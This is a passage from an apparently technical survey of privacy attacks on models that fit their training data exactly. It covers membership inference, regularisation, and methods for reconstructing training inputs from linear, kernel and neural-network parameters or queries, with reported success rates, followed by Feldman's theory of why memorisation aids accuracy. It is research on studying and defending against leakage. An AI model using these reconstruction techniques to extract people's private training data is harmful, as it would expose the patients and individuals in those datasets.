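The blind attack can work without label noise. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues imagine a hospital that fits a smooth curve to a patient's blood glucose readings from irregular visits. The attacker wants to know whether the patient visited at a particular time. The readings contain no noise, but the attacker's advantage still rose as the model used more frequencies to draw the curve. The same happened with a model whose inputs were noisy mixtures of 20 hidden features, and with a simple non-linear network whose first layer was random.

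### Does regularisation help?

A ridge penalty stops the model from fitting the labels exactly, but it does not necessarily hide which examples were in the training set. Tan and colleagues proved formulas for the blind attacker's advantage under a ridge penalty. For heavily overparameterised models in their Gaussian setting, strengthening the penalty never lowered the advantage and often raised it. The penalty shrinks predictions towards zero for both members and non-members, but it shrinks those for non-members proportionally more, which makes the two distributions easier to tell apart.

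They also compared two ways of trading accuracy for privacy. One was to use fewer parameters, and the other was to keep them all and add random noise to the answers. The trade-offs were essentially the same. However, their calculation adds noise only to answers about non-members, so that these vary as much as answers about members. To do this, an operator would have to look up each query in the training set.

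*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which regularisation does help. It studies logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, on data much like the running example. The attacker knows the label and flags any example whose loss falls below a threshold. If the ridge penalty stays fixed while the number of weak features grows, the attack's advantage tends to 1, even though these data are known to allow benign overfitting.

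The result changes if the penalty grows with the model. The researchers trained networks of different widths to classify shopping records and images and to translate text, and regularised them by stopping training early. When they stopped each network at its best accuracy, the wider networks predicted better but leaked more. When they stopped all the networks at the same membership advantage, the wider ones had lower test error, and when they stopped them at the same test error, the wider ones leaked less. The wide networks seem to learn the general pattern faster than they memorise individual examples.

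Early stopping helps because it ends training before the model has memorised as much as it could, so its benefit is little evidence in favour of interpolation. Tan and colleagues saw the attacker's advantage keep rising with further training even where the test error had stopped changing, so someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice the growing leak. They don't recommend early stopping as a sufficient defence.

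### Stored and expressed information

The attacks above succeed because a benign interpolator holds information that barely affects its predictions elsewhere. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) measures this stored information separately from its effect on predictions. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about a label once its input is known. Given the training inputs, the $n$ labels together have $nH(Y \mid X)$ bits of uncertainty. The trained interpolator removes all of this uncertainty, because querying it on those inputs returns the labels. Every interpolator therefore stores exactly $nH(Y \mid X)$ bits of label noise, however well or badly it predicts.

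For the hospital's 10,000 yes-or-no diagnoses with 5% errors, this comes to about 2,860 bits, less than 400 bytes. Real-valued labels have no such limit. An interpolator stores infinite information about them in principle, and in practice about one more bit per example each time the precision doubles. This is also why an exact match is such strong evidence of membership when labels are continuous.

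Expressed information measures how much the choice of training set affects a model's prediction at a fresh input. If we retrain the model many times on new samples and its prediction at that input is always the same, the expressed information there is zero. If it predicts "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the expressed information is one bit. A model's excess risk depends on this quantity and on how often its most common prediction is wrong. For minimum-norm interpolation, Nikolaou shows that the corresponding quantity under squared loss, counting only the randomness of the labels, is the variance term from Bartlett and colleagues' analysis. This term is small when overfitting is benign, so the interpolator expresses almost none of the label noise even though it stores all of it.

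The clearest case is memorise-and-smooth, a method built for the purpose. It stores the training set as a look-up table. If a query is in the table, it returns the recorded label. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the query's informative feature. In Nikolaou's test task, each input has one informative feature with eight possible values, plus 16 random bits unrelated to the label. The clean label depends on the informative feature and is flipped at random for 15% of examples on average. A new input almost never matches a training input, so a wrong label in the table almost never affects a new prediction.

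The table below compares five learning methods trained on 4,096 examples. A decision tree splits the data repeatedly until each group has a single label. A random forest averages many such trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors.

| Method | Training error | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
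| Random forest | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.001 | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Decision tree | 0.001 | 0.660 | 0.131 |

All five fit the training labels, apart from a few identical inputs with conflicting labels that no method could fit. Each stores about 2,437 bits of label noise, but their excess risks differ by a factor of more than 100.

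Expressed information is an average over fresh inputs, but an attacker who has the 4,096 training inputs can send them all to the memorise-and-smooth model and get back every label, including the wrong ones. This attacker learns as much from the model as from the decision tree.

Which method reveals more about membership depends on the attacker. Suppose the attacker doesn't know an input's label but knows the majority answer for each value of the informative feature. If memorise-and-smooth gives a different answer, the input was almost certainly in the training set, so the attacker can identify the 15% of members with flipped labels. The same attack fails against the nearest-neighbour method, at least with a large training set. For an input outside the training set, nearest-neighbour returns the noisy label of a training example, so its answer differs from the majority as often for non-members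 as for members.

Nearest neighbour is the worse predictor, and it leaks more than memorise-and-smooth to an attacker who has the label but less to one who doesn't. The attack that checks whether the prediction matches the label has an advantage equal to the test error, which is 0.27 for nearest neighbour and 0.15 for memorise-and-smooth.

### Limits that hold for every attack

Nikolaou also derives a minimum for how much any interpolator reveals about membership. In the setup, $2n$ examples are arranged in $n$ pairs, and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. Someone who has all the pairs and the trained model has, on average, at least $\tfrac{n}{2}(\text{test error})^2$ nats of information about the coin tosses. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The test error cannot fall below the error of the best predictor, so every interpolator of noisy labels reveals some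 information about membership. With 15% noise, the minimum is only about 0.011 nats per pair, compared with 0.69 nats for knowing the outcome of a toss with certainty.

Aubinais and colleagues study how well the best conceivable attack could do when the attacker has the model's parameters, since the failure of known attacks doesn't prove that a model is safe. For training methods that use the data only through averages, they show that the attacker's edge over trivial guessing is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and the constant depends on the method and the data. Roughly, replacing one example moves an average by about $1/n$, while the average already varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from one random training set to another, so the effect of one example is hard to detect.

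A similar result holds for discrete data, such as a table of categories. Under certain assumptions, the largest leak that any training method could cause also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, multiplied by a measure of how diverse the data are. If many people have identical records, even a model that published its training set would reveal little about who was in it.

Neither result gives much protection in the cases above. With continuous noisy labels, checking for zero loss identifies the members of an interpolator's training set at every $n$. Nikolaou's task has discrete data, but with 524,288 possible inputs and only 4,096 examples, hardly any input repeats, so a method that published its training set would expose nearly everyone in it.

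### Attackers who know only part of the input

An attacker may know only part of a training input. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, split each input into a core part that determines the label and a spurious part unrelated to it. In a photograph, these could be the object and its background. The attacker knows the background of a training image, replaces the object with something else or a blank, and asks the model for a label. If the answer is related to the original label, the model must have memorised the link between that background and that label.

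Their analysis covers linear regression on features $\varphi(z)$ computed from the input $z$. Let $f$ be the trained interpolator and $f_{-1}$ the one trained without example 1, whose input is $z_1$ and label $y_1$. Adding the example changes the parameters only along the part of $\varphi(z_1)$ that the other examples' features don't already span, and by just enough to fit $y_1$. The prediction at any query $z$ therefore changes by

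$$f(z) - f_{-1}(z) = F(z, z_1)\,\bigl(y_1 - f_{-1}(z_1)\bigr), \qquad F(z,z_1) = \frac{\varphi(z)^\top P^\perp \varphi(z_1)}{\|P^\perp\varphi(z_1)\|^2},$$

where $P^\perp$ removes whatever the other examples span. The bracket is the stability term. It is the error the model would have made on example 1 without training on it, and its average square is the test error. The factor $F$ is the feature alignment between the query and the training input. It equals 1 when the attacker queries the exact training input, and the full label comes back.

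With only the background, the alignment is usually below 1. Bombari and Mondelli prove that for two standard models of wide networks it settles near a constant $\gamma$, the same for every training example. The covariance between the model's answer and the true label is then at most the product of $\gamma$, the square root of the test error, and the label's standard deviation. The leak is small if the model predicts well or the alignment is low.

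The constant $\gamma$ depends on the share $\alpha$ of the input that the attacker knows and on the network's activation function, the non-linear step applied inside each unit. In one of the two models, when the attacker knows half of the input, $\gamma = \alpha^2 = 0.25$ with one activation function but only $\alpha^8 \approx 0.004$ with another. Because $\gamma$ is never zero, some memorisation of the background remains as long as there is test error.

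To test this, the researchers added a border of random noise to handwritten digits and small photographs, trained models on the bordered images, and then queried the models with the border alone. With more training images, test accuracy rose and the attacker recovered fewer labels. Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks showed the same pattern. *Privacy at Interpolation* applies the same two-part analysis to attacks that try to recover information about training examples, and concludes that privacy strengthens as generalisation improves.

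That conclusion depends on where the test error comes from. In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the core part determines the label, so a model that learns the rule can predict each training label without having trained on that example, and the stability term goes to zero. With noisy labels, the stability term cannot go to zero, because even the best predictor would miss $y_1$ by the amount of noise in that label.

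In the running example, suppose the attacker knows half of an example's weak directions and none of the strong ones, and sets everything else to zero. The alignment is then just under one half, so the model's answer contains nearly half of the stability term. The other training examples disturb the answer by only about 0.07 of the noise's standard deviation, so the attacker can estimate the stability term to within about 0.15 standard deviations. Most of that term is the noise in the example's label, which better generalisation would not remove. To recover the label from this noise, the attacker would still need the strong directions, which determine the clean target.

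## Can the training inputs be reconstructed from an interpolator?

The attackers in the previous section already had all or part of a training input. An attacker who has none of it can try to reconstruct the training data from the model. If a linear interpolator has only one output, infinitely many training sets lead to the same parameters, but if it has as many outputs as training examples, an attacker who knows the labels can recover every input.

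### Linear models with one output

Suppose the attacker has the parameters $\hat\theta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$ of the minimum-norm interpolator. Take any $n$-by-$n$ rotation matrix $Q$, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, and replace the training inputs with $QX$ and the labels with $Qy$. Each new example is a mixture of the old ones. The interpolator for the new data is

$$(QX)^\top (QXX^\top Q^\top)^{-1}Qy = X^\top Q^\top Q\,(XX^\top)^{-1}Q^\top Q\,y = \hat\theta.$$

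With two examples, a 45-degree rotation replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ (up to order and sign), and mixes the labels in the same way. Both datasets give the same parameters, so the parameters alone can't identify either input. If the inputs and noise are Gaussian with mean zero, the rotated dataset is just as probable as the real one, so knowing the distribution doesn't help the attacker.

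Statisticians have used this property to share data in masked form, publishing $QX$ and $Qy$ instead of the originals. As *Logistic Regression Model for Differentially-Private Matrix Masked Data* (2024) explains, ordinary least squares gives the same result on the masked data. Masking does not guarantee privacy, though. *A Critical Overview of Privacy-Preserving Approaches for Collaborative Forecasting* (2020) describes attackers who know a few of the original records and use them to estimate the masking matrix. *Reducing Noise Level in Differential Privacy through Matrix Masking* (2022) notes that rotation alone does not satisfy differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one example barely changes the distribution of the published data. Someone with only $\hat\theta$ knows less than someone with the masked data, since anyone can compute $\hat\theta$ from $QX$ and $Qy$.

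An attacker who knows more about the data can remove the ambiguity. If every field in a patient's record is a whole number, for example, the attacker can rule out almost every rotation because it would produce fractions. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider a much stronger attacker, who has every training example but one. They show that this attacker can recover the last example from a linear or logistic regression that has an intercept and a unique optimum. (A ridge penalty, however small, makes the optimum unique.) At the optimum, the sum of each training example's error times its input must balance the penalty. The attacker can compute every term except the missing example's, which is an unknown error times an unknown input. The intercept acts as an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so the missing term's value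 in that coordinate is the error, and dividing the term by the error gives the input. Balle and colleagues note that whether the model overfits or generalises well "plays no role in the attack's success".

If there is only one training example, the interpolator is $\hat\theta = yx/\|x\|^2$. This is a multiple of the input, so it reveals the input's direction up to sign. An attacker who also knows the label can recover the whole input as $x = y\hat\theta/\|\hat\theta\|^2$.

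Something close to this can happen in a larger dataset if one label is badly wrong. The running example has 100 training examples, 5 strong directions, 10,000 weak ones, and noise of variance 1. Suppose a typing error makes one label too high by 50. The mislabelled example then accounts for about 90% of the squared length of $\hat\theta$ in the weak directions, where the interpolator fits most of the noise. An attacker who knew of the error could use $\hat\theta$ to closely approximate the direction of that patient's weak features, but not the strong features.

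### One label per example

A linear model with several outputs has a column of parameters for each, which together form the matrix $W = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y$, where $Y$ holds the labels. Suppose the model names the person in a photograph, and each person appears in the training set once. Every example then has its own label, and $Y$ is the identity matrix, with a 1 for the right name and 0 for the others. This leaves $W = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$, which is the pseudoinverse of $X$. Inverting it again returns the data:

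$$W^\top W = (XX^\top)^{-1}XX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1} = (XX^\top)^{-1}, \qquad W(W^\top W)^{-1} = X^\top.$$

The attacker recovers every training input in full. A rotated dataset would give the same $W$, but its labels would be the rows of $Q$ instead of ones and zeros, so an attacker who knows what the labels look like can rule it out.

This doesn't require clean or unique labels. Suppose a hospital's model predicts 100 different noisy measurements for each of the 100 patients in the running example. If the attacker has the recorded measurements, and they form an invertible matrix $Y$, then $WY^{-1}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, and taking the pseudoinverse again gives all 10,005 numbers for every patient. (If $Y$ is nearly singular, rounding errors in the parameters will blur the result.) Each of the 100 outputs can still overfit benignly, because the conditions for benign overfitting concern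 the variances of the inputs, which haven't changed. A model can therefore overfit benignly whether an attacker can reconstruct all of its training inputs or none of them.

Query access is enough for these attacks if the service accepts arbitrary inputs. A query with 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the others returns the parameters for that coordinate, so 10,005 queries return all of $W$.

### Kernel models

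The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the inner product between the features that kernel regression computes from two inputs. The trained model is linear in those features, and it predicts with a weighted sum over the training inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

Rotating the training features would give the same model. But for many common kernels, no input has features that are a mixture of two other inputs' features, so the rotated dataset doesn't correspond to any real inputs. This makes reconstruction possible even with one output.

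Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, turn this into an attack that needs only queries. The attacker knows the kernel, sends the model many inputs and records its answers. They then start from random candidate inputs and coefficients, and adjust both until a kernel model built from the candidates gives the same answers. The paper proves that the candidates will include every training input exactly, with probability 1, under these conditions:

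- The kernel is strictly positive definite, which means that the matrix of kernel values between any set of distinct inputs is positive definite, and so invertible.
- The kernel is almost analytic, which means that it equals a convergent power series near every pair of inputs, apart from isolated points such as the kink in the Laplace kernel where the two inputs coincide.
- The training inputs are distinct, and each has a non-zero coefficient.
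- The attacker draws more than $n(d+2)$ queries at random from a distribution with a density, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ can use any upper bound on it, both here and for the number of candidates.
- The candidates reproduce the model's answers exactly.

The proof first shows that the query answers determine the whole function. A set of $n$ candidates has $n(d+1)$ adjustable numbers, and each query gives one equation in them. With more than $n(d+1)$ equations at random points, the chance that any wrong function satisfies them all is zero. The other $n$ queries allow for the kernel's exceptional points.

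The second step shows that the function determines the inputs. Suppose two sets of inputs and non-zero coefficients give the same function everywhere. Subtracting one sum from the other gives $\sum_i b_i k(z,u_i) = 0$ for every $z$, where $u_1, \dots, u_r$ are the distinct inputs in the two sets. Setting $z$ to each $u_j$ in turn gives the linear system $Kb = 0$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix. Since $K$ is invertible, every $b_i$ is zero. An input in only one set would have a non-zero $b_i$, so the two sets are identical.

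Neither step uses the labels, the noise or the error on new cases, so the theorem holds whether overfitting is benign, tempered (as with the Laplace kernel) or catastrophic (as with the Gaussian kernel). It also covers models with a ridge penalty, which don't interpolate. Continuous label noise can even help the attacker, because it practically rules out coefficients of zero. In an interpolator, an example's coefficient is zero only if a model trained on the other examples would have predicted its label exactly.

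Barzilai and colleagues tested the attack on models trained to predict 40 attributes, such as glasses, from 500 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each photograph had 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values. The attacker queried the models with 162,770 other face photographs and didn't need labels for them. The researchers counted a training image as reconstructed if it and one of the candidates were each other's closest match. By this lenient measure, the attack recovered 81% of the training images from the Laplace kernel and 57% from the Gaussian kernel. When they also required a visual match that met a standard earlier work had treated as high quality, the shares fell to 57% for the Laplace kernel and 40% for the Gaussian.

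The theorem would require more than 6.1 million queries here. However, each query returned 40 numbers, and the researchers suggest that with $C$ outputs about $n(d+C)/C$ queries should be enough. That comes to 154,100, slightly fewer than they used. A service that returned only its top answer, or rounded its outputs heavily, would give the attacker much less information.

### Identifying the data and finding it

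The theorem is about identifiability, which means that only one set of inputs is consistent with what the attacker sees. It doesn't provide a method for finding that set. The search is non-convex, so an optimiser can get stuck at candidates that fit the answers fairly well but are wrong.

Barzilai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10. It closely matched 77% of the training images for the Laplace kernel, but only 4.6% for the neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation to very wide networks. The theorem covers both kernels, so the difference comes from the search and from limited numerical precision. Using 700 candidates instead of 500 raised the share for the Laplace kernel to 96.6%. Barzilai and colleagues leave open how hard it is in general to get near a minimum.

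A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better optimiser might succeed with the same information. But if many datasets fit the model equally well, as in the single-output linear case, no optimiser can identify the real one without other knowledge.

### How many parameters does reconstruction take?

A model needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ labels, but the $n$ inputs, each of dimension $d$, contain $dn$ numbers. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an attacker can reconstruct the whole training set once the number of parameters $p$ is well above $dn$. The paper studies random features models, two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Training changes only the $p$ parameters of the second layer and produces the minimum-norm interpolator on the features. The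 attacker has access to both layers.

Their main theorem assumes independent inputs of length $\sqrt d$ without heavy tails, at most on the order of $d$ examples, and $p$ growing faster than $nd\log^2 d$. The activation function must be smooth and non-linear and satisfy some technical conditions. Suppose the attacker finds $n$ candidate inputs whose features can be combined to give the features of every training input. Then, with very high probability, each candidate's distance from some training input is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. Several candidates could still be close to the same training input. The paper rules this out only for $n = 2$, though the researchers suspect it can be ruled out in general.

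The theorem also assumes that the attacker can check candidates against the $n$-dimensional space that the training features span, but a real attacker knows only one vector in that space, $\hat\theta$. The practical attack therefore looks for candidates whose features can be combined to give $\hat\theta$. Iurada and colleagues haven't proved that this is enough, but it was in their experiments once $p$ was well above $dn$.

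One experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks. Each has 3,072 values, so $dn$ is 307,200. The training error reached zero when $p$ passed 100, but the reconstruction error fell only when $p$ reached about $dn$. At ten times $dn$, the reconstructed photographs looked the same as the originals. The same two thresholds appeared with random inputs and noisy labels, so this kind of attack also works on models that have fitted noise.

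Some reconstructions came out as photographic negatives. This can happen with the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, because the non-linear part of its response is the same for an input and its negative. A different activation fixed the problem. The theorem fails altogether with a linear activation, because mixtures of the training inputs fit just as well, as in the rotation argument.

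*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for an attacker who has only the random features model. If the attacker solves the search problem exactly and the model is wide enough, every training input has a candidate closer to it than the smallest distance between any two training inputs. The required width is far above $dn$ and grows at least as fast as $dn^4$, which is about $3 \times 10^{11}$ for the 100 photographs, ignoring constants. It also rises steeply if any example has a coefficient near zero, which happens when the other examples predict its label well. If the data lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, $r$ replaces $d$ in the bound.

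Iurada and colleagues cautiously suspect that if $p$ is far below $dn$, nobody can reconstruct the whole dataset without other knowledge, because at fixed precision the parameters hold too few bits. The model could still store some of the examples, though, and the researchers suggest that outliers might be recoverable below the threshold.

### Trained neural networks

The first attack to recover many training images from the parameters of an ordinary classifier came from Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. It relies on a theorem about networks trained to separate two classes. For a broad family of ReLU networks, long training with very small steps moves the parameters towards a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem. This problem asks for the smallest parameters that give every training example an output of at least 1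 in the right direction, so its solution plays the same role as the minimum-norm interpolator. At a stationary point,

$$\theta = \lambda_1 y_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 y_2 g_2 + \dots + \lambda_n y_n g_n,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and the gradient $g_i$ measures how the network's output for $x_i$ changes with each parameter. The weights $\lambda_i$ are zero or positive, and they can be positive only for examples on the margin, whose output is exactly 1 in the right direction. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for inputs and weights that satisfy the equation.

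Haim and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 500 images and recovered dozens of recognisable, slightly noisy training images from each network. The networks' test accuracy was 78% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 88% for handwritten digits. They fitted every label, but the labels had no added noise, so the experiment did not test benign overfitting. The researchers ran the reconstruction search 100 times for each network and picked the best of about 100,000 candidates by comparing them with the true training images, which a real attacker would not have.

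The table compares the attacks by how many numbers the attacker had to work with and how many input values were unknown.

| Model | Parameters or answers used | Unknown input values ($dn$) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, one output | 10,005 | 1,000,500 | Not identifiable |
| Running example, 100 outputs with known labels | 1,000,500 | 1,000,500 | All inputs, in exact arithmetic |
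| Random features, 100 photographs (Iurada and colleagues) | 3,072,000 | 307,200 | All 100 photographs |
| Trained network, 500 photographs (Haim and colleagues) | 4,074,000 | 1,536,000 | Dozens of photographs |
| Laplace kernel, 500 faces (Barzilai and colleagues) | 6,510,800 | 6,144,000 | 57% closely matched |

Even with more equations than unknowns, it may be impossible to reconstruct the training inputs, because the equations may repeat the same information. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, show this for two-layer networks at a stationary point. With a linear activation, the parameters determine only the sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, however wide the network is. If the activation squares its input, they determine only the matrix $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i x_i^\top$, which many different datasets share. If it raises its input to the third power or higher, they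 almost always determine every example on the margin, provided the inputs have length 1, none is a linear combination of the others, and the network is wide enough. For the third power, the network needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ hidden units, where $d$ is the input dimension, or about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 photographs.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that, for ReLU networks, Haim and colleagues' search has infinitely many perfect solutions if the attacker knows nothing about the data. In a two-layer network, the gradient is a linear function of the input as long as the same hidden units stay active. A solution can therefore replace one training input with two points on opposite sides of it, splitting its weight between them so that their weighted average is the original input. It can also merge two inputs with the same label and the same active units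 into one. If the training inputs don't span the whole space, some perfect solutions are arbitrarily far from the real data, because the hidden units ignore the unused directions and points can move freely along them.

Refael and colleagues also tested how much prior knowledge matters. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere and started the attack from spheres of different radii. All the runs fitted the equation about equally well, but those that started farther from the true radius gave worse reconstructions. In another test, they shifted every pixel value of the CIFAR-10 training images by a constant unknown to the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague traces of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed completely.

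This defence is weaker than it may seem because attackers usually know something about the data. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows the normal range of pixel values, and Haim and colleagues used that range in their search. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also infer a secret shift from the model itself. Knowing the pixel range doesn't rule out every false reconstruction, though, since the average of two photographs also has valid pixel values.

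The two papers also differ on the effect of longer training. Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions. Refael and colleagues argue that it makes a network less vulnerable to reconstruction, because the false solutions can lie farther from the data as the network approaches a stationary point. Their argument assumes an attacker without prior knowledge, so both papers could be right.

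Proofs that such an attack succeeds on ReLU networks cover much simpler cases. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) studies two-layer networks whose input is a single number. The network's output is then a line with kinks, and the attacker looks for the points where it crosses the margin. Roughly, each stretch of the line contains at most four such crossings, and at least one is a training input. The attacker therefore gets a finite list in which at least a quarter of the entries are training inputs, but doesn't know which ones. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the margin, that the network has reached a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, and that one hidden unit is active on every training example. For high-dimensional inputs, the paper proves only that membership inference succeeds.

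## Why might accuracy require memorising rare examples?

A developer could train a model not to memorise, without losing accuracy, if memorised labels never helped it predict. In the running example with 5 strong and 10,000 weak directions, a regression that used only the strong directions would predict new cases about as well as the interpolator, without fitting every label exactly. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that many real datasets are different because they contain many rare kinds of case, and a model may have only one example of each to learn from.

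### The memorisation score

Feldman's memorisation score puts the train-again test from the first section into a formula. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $S$ the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $h$ the trained model. The memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the network's starting values. A score near 1 means the model gives the recorded label only because it trained on that example. A score near 0 usually means the other examples would have led to the same label. Feldman treats a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

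The score, averaged over examples and training sets, equals the error on new cases of a model trained on one fewer example, minus the error on the training set. An interpolator has no training error, so its average score is its test error. In the hospital program, nearly all of that average comes from the wrong diagnoses, and memorising those doesn't improve predictions for new patients. Feldman's argument is about datasets in which memorising some of the labels does help with new cases.

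### The cost of leaving a singleton unfitted

In Feldman's model the data come from $N$ subpopulations, each with a single correct label. One subpopulation could be close-up photographs of a particular bird species. The learner knows roughly what mix of common and rare subpopulations to expect, but not which ones are common. The model represents this by drawing each subpopulation's frequency independently from a list, then rescaling the frequencies to add up to 1. It draws the labels separately, so knowing a label doesn't help predict how common its subpopulation is. In the simplest version, all members of a subpopulation are identical and all labels are correct.

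Suppose a subpopulation turns up exactly once among $n$ training examples. If its frequency is $\alpha$, the probability of this is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. Weighting every possible frequency by that probability gives the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

A model that gets a singleton wrong will also get every future member of its subpopulation wrong, and on average these make up a share $\tau_1$ of all future cases. Feldman's theorem follows from this:

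$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons not fitted}).$$

The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on. The lowest possible error here means the lowest that any algorithm could achieve with $n$ examples. An algorithm reaches it, without knowing the list of frequencies, by fitting every label and making the best guess elsewhere.

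Feldman's main numerical example uses the Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. Their subpopulations account for 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8%, of future cases. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that ignores the singletons is right on a tenth of those cases, so its overall error is about 7 percentage points higher than it needs to be. Even the best algorithm is wrong about 15% of the time, because the training set misses many subpopulations. With two labels, the extra error is about 4 points and the lowest possible error is 8.5%.

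Almost all the accuracy lost by ignoring singletons comes from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$. Much more common subpopulations appear many times in the training set, and much rarer ones hardly ever come up again. Feldman proves that if no frequencies lie near $1/n$, a learner can ignore every singleton with negligible loss of accuracy, even when singletons make up a large part of the training set. A long tail of rare cases therefore doesn't by itself make memorisation necessary for accuracy.

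The next table gives Feldman's figures for ten labels and Zipf frequencies when every memorisation score is at most 0.5, for example because of heavy regularisation.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Privacy guarantees limit how much a model can memorise. If a dataset combined 50,000 examples from a majority group like the one in the first row with 10,000 from a minority group like the one in the second, the same limit would reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the minority as for the majority.

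### Why a learner can't memorise only the useful examples

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with yes-or-no labels. Half of all cases come from 500 fairly common subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 very rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. The training set will then contain about 184 singletons (examples that are the only one from their subpopulation) from the fairly common subpopulations and about 500 from the very rare ones. If nothing else in the data predicts their labels, memorising the 184 lowers the error on new cases by about 9 percentage points, while memorising the 500 lowers it by about 0.025 points.

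A subpopulation seen once looks the same whether its frequency is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so each of the 684 singletons has a 27% chance of being one of the 184 useful ones. The learner has to memorise them all to get the benefit of those 184. The model therefore stores the labels of the other 500 people for almost no gain in accuracy, which an algorithm given the frequencies would avoid.

The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of diagnoses are wrong, and the other records don't help to predict the diagnosis of a patient with a rare combination of symptoms. The recorded diagnosis is then right with probability 0.95, and the alternative with probability 0.05. The model should fit the recorded diagnosis, and Feldman shows that not doing so raises the expected error by $\tau_1$ times the difference between these probabilities, here 0.9. About one in twenty of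 the singleton labels the model fits will be wrong, and it will repeat those mistakes for later patients of the same kind.

If the training set had fifty such patients, the right diagnosis would be clear from the majority, and fitting an occasional wrong label would be unnecessary or harmful. So Feldman's theory requires fitting noisy labels only where there is too little other evidence to correct them, and doesn't favour interpolating noisy data in general.

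### How this fits with benign overfitting

Real inputs are almost never identical. As with the hospital's records, this means that a model's answers on its training inputs have almost no direct effect on its accuracy, which Feldman acknowledges.

For realistic data, the theory therefore also needs to assume coupling, meaning that a model's prediction on a training input tends to match its predictions on the rest of that input's subpopulation. The strength of coupling, $\lambda$, ranges from 0 to 1, and the excess error per unfitted singleton becomes $\lambda\tau_1$. For the nearest-neighbour method, $\lambda$ is 1 if each subpopulation forms a tight cluster far from the others. Feldman proves that $\lambda$ is also close to 1 for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, when members of one subpopulation point in similar directions and different subpopulations are nearly at right angles.

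The running example has much the same geometry as Feldman's linear classifiers, except that fresh inputs have almost no component along any training input's own direction, so noise fitted along that direction barely affects their predictions. In Feldman's classifiers, new members of the subpopulation do share the singleton's direction, so fitting its label improves the predictions for all of them if the label is right and makes them wrong if it is not. Whether memorisation is harmless or necessary depends on whether future cases resemble the memorised one, and a real dataset can contain examples of both kinds.

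The two theories also use different benchmarks. Overfitting is benign when the model comes close to the best possible predictor, which requires enough data to learn the whole signal. Feldman compares the model with the best that any algorithm could do from the same training set, and even that algorithm may be wrong 15% of the time. A model can therefore need to memorise to do as well as its training set allows, yet still be too far from the best possible predictor for its overfitting to be benign.

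Feldman also points out that for the problems in which interpolation is provably harmless, some method that doesn't interpolate does at least as well. Those theorems show that a model can fit noise and still predict well, but they don't explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit their training sets almost perfectly. The long-tail theory is meant to explain that.

### When linear regression has to fit the noise

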